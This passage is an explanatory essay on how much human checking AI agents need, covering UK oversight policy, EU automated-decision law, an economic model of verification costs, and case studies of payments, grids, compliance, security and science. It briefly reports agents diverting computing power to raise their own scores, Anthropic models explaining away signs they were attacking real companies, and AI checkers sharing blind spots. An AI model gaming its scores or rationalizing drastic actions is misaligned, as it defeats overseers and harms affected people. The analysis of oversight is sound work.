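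Drexler accepts this for fast decisions such as launching defensive missiles or trading shares, but not for strategy. A system that can make excellent decisions can also offer people excellent options, and they usually have time to choose. The United States, for example, has spent decades planning a nuclear strategy that provides for a very fast response. Leaders also have their own reasons to keep their authority. The argument is persuasive for decisions that people can make in advance, but weaker where the situation changes too quickly for advance rules to cover. It also gives a company little reason to keep paying reviewers for routine work.

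AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* disputes the idea of an unstoppable race more directly, arguing that talk of AGI gives the technology a "veneer of inevitability" and governments an excuse for doing nothing. It also says that the US government, under both Biden and Trump, has used investment, executive power and regulatory inaction to push American AI companies ahead. If so, the pressure to build agents comes partly from policies that governments could change. "Unavoidable" is then too strong a word for it, although commercial demand for agents would remain even if those policies changed.

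### Human control in policy and law

On 30 November 2026 the UK's prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked countries to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". Self (2026) reports in *Burnham* that he told a parliamentary committee that AI could soon improve itself without human direction. The day before, the directors of the government's AI Security Institute had written to Burnham that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently does what its developers intend, according to Faisal (2026) in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*.

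The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four "guardrails", by which it means principles for governments and companies rather than software:

- AI does what people want, and they can notice when it goes wrong and intervene;
- developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
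- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Britain hopes to turn these into a "Manchester Compact" during its presidency of the G20 in 2027, and the AI Security Institute will publish details of new international standards for discussion. The proposal is not yet binding, and it doesn't limit how long an agent may work or what it may do alone. An agent could run for a week without approval and still satisfy the first principle if people could notice a problem and stop it in time. The low refusal rates in Anthropic's experiment suggest that this condition is harder to meet than it sounds.

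Since 2018, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation has given people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions, such as when the person explicitly consents. The rule applies to some systems that never act, but it does not stop an agent from rewriting software or searching for a proof.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. SCHUFA gives a bank the probability that someone will repay a loan, and the bank decides whether to lend. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it. So under EU law, a system that only reports a number can count as making the decision, depending on how people use the number.

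## Which tasks suit which design

A bank that follows SCHUFA's score without checking it has in effect decided that checking is not worth the effort. That is the right decision for some tasks, depending on how much effort a check takes, how often the system is wrong and how much harm a mistake does.

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) base a theory of the whole economy on the cost of checking. They argue that AI is lowering the cost of work much faster than people can learn to judge the results, so the scarce resource will be human checking rather than intelligence.

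### Four zones of work

In the model, the cost of having an AI agent do a task (the cost to automate) rises with the task's difficulty and falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. Firms use an agent when this cost is lower than a person's wage for the same work.

The cost to verify is what it costs a person to establish whether the result is right:

cost to verify = wage × delay / experience.

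The delay is the time it takes to find out whether a result is right. It is milliseconds for a programming error that a compiler detects and years for an investment in a new company. Experts can use their experience to judge a result before then. A check is affordable if it costs less than the verification budget, the most anyone will pay to make the result safe.

The formula counts waiting time as well as work, because somebody remains liable for the result during the wait. That makes sense for an investment, but it overstates how hard it is to check tomorrow's weather forecast, which only requires waiting a day and looking out of the window.

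Suppose an economy has 100 tasks. Agents can do 60 of them for less than the human wage, people can afford to check 50, and 35 tasks belong to both groups. The model then has four zones:

| Zone | Cheap to automate? | Affordable to check? | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe industrial | Yes | Yes | 35 | Writing a short program that has good tests |
| Runaway risk | Yes | No | 25 | Writing a code base too large for anyone to audit line by line |
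| Human artisan | No | Yes | 15 | Mending a leaking pipe |
| Pure tacit | No | No | 25 | Choosing which new company to back |

Catalini and colleagues define the measurability gap as the difference between what agents can do and what people can afford to check. In this economy, agents can cheaply do 60 of the 100 tasks and people can afford to check 50, so the gap is 10 percentage points. The gap understates the danger, as Catalini and colleagues acknowledge, because agents can cheaply do 25 tasks that nobody can afford to check. If agents became cheap enough for all 100 tasks, there would be 50 such tasks and the gap would also be 50 percentage points.

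Firms still have a reason to use agents in the runaway zone, because the firms keep the savings while other people bear part of the harm. The harm can also stay hidden for a long time. An AI tutor might raise students' satisfaction by giving away answers, and nobody would notice the harm until the students had to work without it. One real case in the paper is Zillow's home-buying business, which collapsed in 2021 after its pricing model systematically overvalued houses.

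### Lost experience and false confidence

In the model, checking becomes more expensive as junior work disappears. People gain experience by practising and lose it over time. If automation halves the hours they practise, their experience eventually halves too, and each check costs twice as much. Experts' corrections also become training data that makes their own work cheaper to automate. Practice on simulated cases could replace some of the lost experience, but it would need funding.

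This prediction assumes fixed wages, but elsewhere in the paper, wages rise faster than experience. If doubling an expert's experience triples the wage, a check by that expert costs 1.5 times as much. Losing experience would then make checks cheaper, though presumably also worse. The formula doesn't measure the quality of a check.

The first step of the argument has the best data. Catalini and colleagues cite a study that found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. The fall was concentrated where AI mostly replaces work, while employment was stable or growing where AI mostly assists people. Catalini told Murray, in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, that "the ladder is breaking." The study suggests that firms are hiring fewer beginners in some jobs. It cannot yet show a shortage of experts, which would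 take years to appear.

Firms may try to save money by using AI to check the work of AI agents. In the model, this produces false confidence because the checker has the same blind spots as the agent. A larger share of the work counts as checked, even though its actual quality falls. Catalini and colleagues assume that shared errors make this problem much worse, but do not estimate by how much.

Kohli's finding that nine judges were only about as useful as two independent ones supports the direction of this claim. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) also reports that a leading model used as a checker accepted wrong maths answers and rejected right ones. A panel of checkers left far fewer errors but took a lot of computation, because every question went to every member. Random audits took little computation but didn't help much.

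However, the model overestimates human checkers. In Anthropic's experiment, an automated check stopped dangerous commands far more often than people did. A checker that shares some of the agent's blind spots can still be better than a tired person, and an exact checker, such as a proof checker, need not share any of them.

These predictions all come from a model that has not been fitted to data, and a different model can give different results. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026), by an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, describes agents that divert computing power from useful work to raising their own scores. When they do, firms need fewer workers and wages fall. The remaining useful work becomes more profitable at the margin, which gives the agents an incentive to return to it, since they also pursue profit. If every firm spends more on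 checking, wages rise and this incentive weakens. More checking therefore doesn't always leave people better off, although a small shift of spending from AI capacity to checking can if firms make it together.

Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible values for the equations, and their central estimates implied little diversion. This is weak evidence because the models were assessing how far systems like themselves can be trusted.

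### When a check pays for itself

A manager with one kind of job to hand over can use a much simpler rule. Suppose an agent succeeds with probability r, an undetected error costs L, and a check costs c and catches a share d of errors. The agent makes an error with probability 1 − r, and the check prevents the loss in a share d of those cases. Checking therefore pays when

c < (1 − r)dL.

Suppose an agent succeeds on 95% of tasks, a check catches 90% of its errors, and each undetected error costs 1,000. The check is then worth up to 0.05 × 0.9 × 1,000 = 45 per task.

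| Agent's success rate | Most a check is worth if an error costs 1,000 | If an error costs 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 180 | 18,000 |
| 95% | 45 | 4,500 |
| 99% | 9 | 900 |
| 99.9% | 0.9 | 90 |

Checking an agent's work is less valuable when the agent is more reliable, but people also tend to give more reliable agents more important jobs. A check on a 99.9% reliable agent is worth twice as much as one on a 95% reliable agent if the more reliable agent's errors do 100 times as much harm.

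The rule also implies that a firm's verification budget depends on how much of the loss it bears. If the firm bears only a tenth of the loss, the check in the example is worth 4.5 to it instead of 45. This is why Catalini and colleagues want strict liability and insurance for harm done by agents. They note that ElevenLabs, a voice AI company, launched an insured voice agent in February 2026.

The rule leaves out the cost of redoing the job after the check catches an error, which *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) includes in its model. It also leaves out good work that the check wrongly rejects. Suppose redoing the job costs 200 and the check rejects 5% of good work. Each caught error then saves 800 instead of 1,000, which reduces the value of the check from 45 to 36. The wrong rejections cost another 0.95 × 0.05 × 200 = 9.5, leaving 26.5.

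Both r and d are hard to measure when errors are rare. *The Verification Tax* (2026) proves a related result about calibration. If errors become ten times rarer, an auditor must examine at least about 100 times as many cases to keep the same precision relative to the error rate, although choosing the cases deliberately can help. People also miss a larger share of rare errors, according to *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), so d may fall as the agent improves. Higher volume can also outweigh a lower error rate, according to the same paper. If AI triples the number of applications to a licensing agency and better screening halves its error rate, harmful approvals still rise by half.

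The rule relies on averages, so it fails when a loss cannot be undone. Suppose an action has a one-in-100,000 chance of causing 10 billion in damage. A check that catches 90% of such cases is worth up to 90,000 to society, but only 900 to a company with assets of 100 million, because the company cannot lose more than it has. Even a correct average does not help people who cannot recover from the one bad case. It is safer to give the agent no means of causing such a loss, or to limit the probability of the loss regardless of the average.

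### Five tasks compared

The rule covers how much effort checking takes and how serious errors are, but a designer also needs to know how fully people can specify the goal, how fast the system must respond and how much it has to explore. Specifying the goal can take a lot of time even when checking takes none. In a model from *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), human effort on a new, hard-to-check project grows with the share of the project that is new plus the share of effort that checking takes. If a 100-hour project is 20% new and checking takes 10%, people have to put in about 30 hours. If checking took no time, they would still have to put in 20, because somebody has to decide what the new parts should do.

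The ratings below are rough, since each row covers several jobs.

| Task | Can people specify the goal? | Cost of checking | Can people reverse errors? | Response time | Exploration | Best fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment program | Mostly | Low for stated rules | Code yes, payments sometimes | Days | Some | Agent drafts, checkers and people control release |
| Electricity grid control | Physical limits, yes | Low with a certificate | A blackout's harm, no | Seconds | Little | Fast controller with a monitor and a proven backup |
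| Compliance checks | Partly | Low if the tool cites its source | Usually, before approval | Hours or days | Little | Checking system, people decide doubtful cases |
| Security defence | Partly | Low for a known hole, high for proof that none exist | Blocked access yes, stolen data no | Seconds to weeks | A lot | Agent searches in isolation, narrow automatic responses |
| Exploratory science | Poorly | High | Usually, outside the laboratory | Weeks or years | Most of the work | Agent explores, people choose what to test |

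### The payment program

Stripe, a payments company, lets agents draft code while people control its release. According to Stripe's *Minions*, its coding agents produce more than 1,300 of the changes it merges each week. People review these changes but write none of the code. A run typically starts with a chat message, and the agent then works unattended because developers' attention is one of the resources Stripe considers scarcest. InfoQ's *Stripe Engineers Deploy Minions, Autonomous Agents Producing Thousands of Pull Requests Weekly* (2026) reports that the code supports more than $1 trillion in payments a year.

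If each review took half an hour, 1,300 of them would fill the working week of about 16 people. Stripe's figures show that a company can run this design on important software, but they don't show that the reviews work. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that the amount of code requiring human approval doesn't measure how closely people look, how many faults get through or whether the reviews ever change the outcome.

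Cheap checks can show a company where to spend its reviewers' time. Suppose the bank's agent writes 1,000 changes, of which 50 are faulty. Having a person review a change costs 30 and catches 90% of faults, and each fault caught prevents a loss of 1,000. Without any other check, reviewing each change is worth up to 45, which is more than it costs. If a test suite first catches 40 of the faulty changes and rejects none of the good ones, only 10 of the remaining 960 are faulty, and a review is worth about 9.4, which is less than it costs.

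Once a change has passed the tests, reviewing it is worth the money only if a fault would cost more than 3,200. The bank could then release a new receipt layout as soon as it passes the tests, and have a person read anything that affects transfers. But the faults that the tests miss are probably harder to see. If reviewers catch only half of them, the threshold rises to 5,760, and the bank might do better to improve its tests than to hire more reviewers.

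*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) also recommends concentrating human attention before consequential steps that are hard to reverse. It adds cases where uncertainty is high or where the action affects people who never delegated anything to the agent. The last case matters for a bank because a double payment harms customers who had no say in how the bank repairs its software.

Reviewers need help as well as time. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes studies in which people examined AI output more carefully when checking took less effort or the consequences of an error were more obvious. An agent could therefore submit each change with its test results and a note of the payments the change could affect.

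A company that wants more agents also needs more checking. In Catalini and colleagues' model, the harm from unchecked work is proportional to

(1 − alignment) × (1 − share checked) × number of agents,

where alignment is 1 if agents do exactly what people want. If people check 80% of the work, raising that to 90% lets the company run twice as many agents with the same expected harm. Going from 90% to 95% doubles the number again. But a check that people perform carelessly adds to the measured share without reducing the harm.

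### Electricity grids

Grid operators must balance supply and demand from second to second, so nobody can approve each adjustment, but they have more time to plan tomorrow's generation. Ammann proposes a different design for each job. A planning tool would recommend a schedule with a guarantee that anyone can check against a formal model, and people would decide whether to use it. For real-time control, engineers would certify the behaviour of a main controller, a monitor and a backup as one system. The main controller could then be a neural network that nobody fully understands. These designs are still aims of ARIA's programme.

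Physical limits, such as the maximum load on a power line, are easy to state precisely, but how much a grid should pay to prepare for rare events is harder to specify. Catalini and colleagues give the example of the 2021 Texas blackouts. The state's energy market rewarded short-term price efficiency but not physical resilience, which contributed to a cascading failure in extreme weather. A controller certified for ordinary conditions could have met its specification until the weather changed.

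An agent working on a power grid should explore in a simulator, because a failed experiment on the live grid could cut off power to hospitals. The agent learns less this way, but the loss is small if engineers already know most of the physics.

### Compliance checks

Compliance staff compare documents with rules, and someone is accountable for the result. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) measured how much AI output these staff would still have to read. The tests covered six kinds of financial document work, including extracting the terms of a fund, screening names against a list and classifying clients under EU rules. Ahuja ran each task three times on every combination of four models and three tool designs.

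Of the 72 combinations, 57 could give a fully correct answer once, which is enough for a typical demonstration. Only 32 also met stricter standards for accuracy, consistency, real citations and useful confidence levels.

| Design of tool | Accuracy | Output people must review | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only does the task | 96.2% | 100% | 9.7 seconds |
| Also cites its source and states its confidence | 94.8% | 49% | 11.9 seconds |
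| Also checks its own answer | 94.8% | 44% | 22.1 seconds |

The aim was to leave errors in no more than 1% of the output. If a tool gives no confidence levels, reviewers can't tell what to skip and have to read everything. With a slightly less accurate tool that gave citations and confidence levels, they could skip half. MASAI similarly saved radiologists time by sorting scans by risk.

The second design met the 1% target in 17 of 20 test conditions and the third in 16. Ahuja counts this against self-checking, but a difference of one condition is too small to mean much. The extra time self-checking takes is a better reason to avoid it.

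Some of these tasks are much easier to hand over to models than others. The models extracted fixed terms without error, but were right only 80% of the time when reconciling a balance with a list of transactions. Once a model had read the figures, an ordinary program could do that arithmetic exactly. When the models summarised long documents, their stated confidence was almost useless for finding errors, so reviewers would have had to reread nearly everything.

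Ahuja worked alone and mostly used artificial documents, which are cleaner than real ones, so a company might find a larger burden. One of the study's answer keys also wrongly classified a client as a professional investor, although the client fell just below every legal threshold. Two models lost marks for giving the right answer, yet every automated check on the study's figures passed. A compliance department with a wrong rule in its system would likewise get consistent results despite the error.

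### Security defence

A defender may have to find weaknesses, respond to an attack or prove that a program has no holes. Agents suit the search for weaknesses because it takes a lot of exploration, and a reported hole is often easy to check. If running the reported attack on a sealed copy of the system opens a protected file, the hole is real. An agent's failure to find a hole is much weaker evidence that none exists, so formal proof is useful for showing that.

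During a cyberattack, the cost of having a person check the system's decision includes the damage done while the system waits. Suppose waiting costs 5,000 on average, and the system is right about an intrusion 95% of the time. If cutting off one office computer by mistake costs 1,000, a check that catches 90% of mistakes saves only 45 on average, so the system should act at once and let a person reconnect the computer later if needed. Wiping a server by mistake might cost 1 million. The same check would then save up to 45,000 on average, so the system should wait.

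A defender can automate a short list of reversible actions and keep people in charge of the rest. The system's permissions should enforce this list, because an agent under pressure might otherwise rationalize a drastic step as part of its task. Anthropic's models similarly explained away signs that they were attacking real companies.

### Exploratory science

Researchers often cannot specify what they are looking for until they have seen it, so a checking system alone would have little to check. An agent can try many more ideas than a person can. A bad idea usually wastes only computing time if it is never shared, but sharing it creates more work for other people. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation and Verification* (2026) observes that a paper's author structures the argument once, but every reader who wants to verify it has to reconstruct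 it.

Suppose an agent writes a paper in an hour and 50 scientists each spend four hours checking it. That is 200 hours of human work, and they may find that the paper is wrong. If the agent spent five more hours making its data, code and reasoning easier to follow, and this halved the checking time, the scientists would save 100 hours. A journal or laboratory could require clear data, code and reasoning before anyone reads the result, much as the bank requires tests to pass before a review.

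In machine-checked mathematics, readers can leave much of the work of checking a result to a proof checker. In most other fields, software can check only parts of a result, such as whether the code runs, the citations exist and the statistics match the data. An agent's result can pass all of these checks and still rest on a worthless idea, so people have to choose which results deserve an experiment. Any experiment that could release something dangerous should also require human approval, because a laboratory accident may be impossible to reverse.
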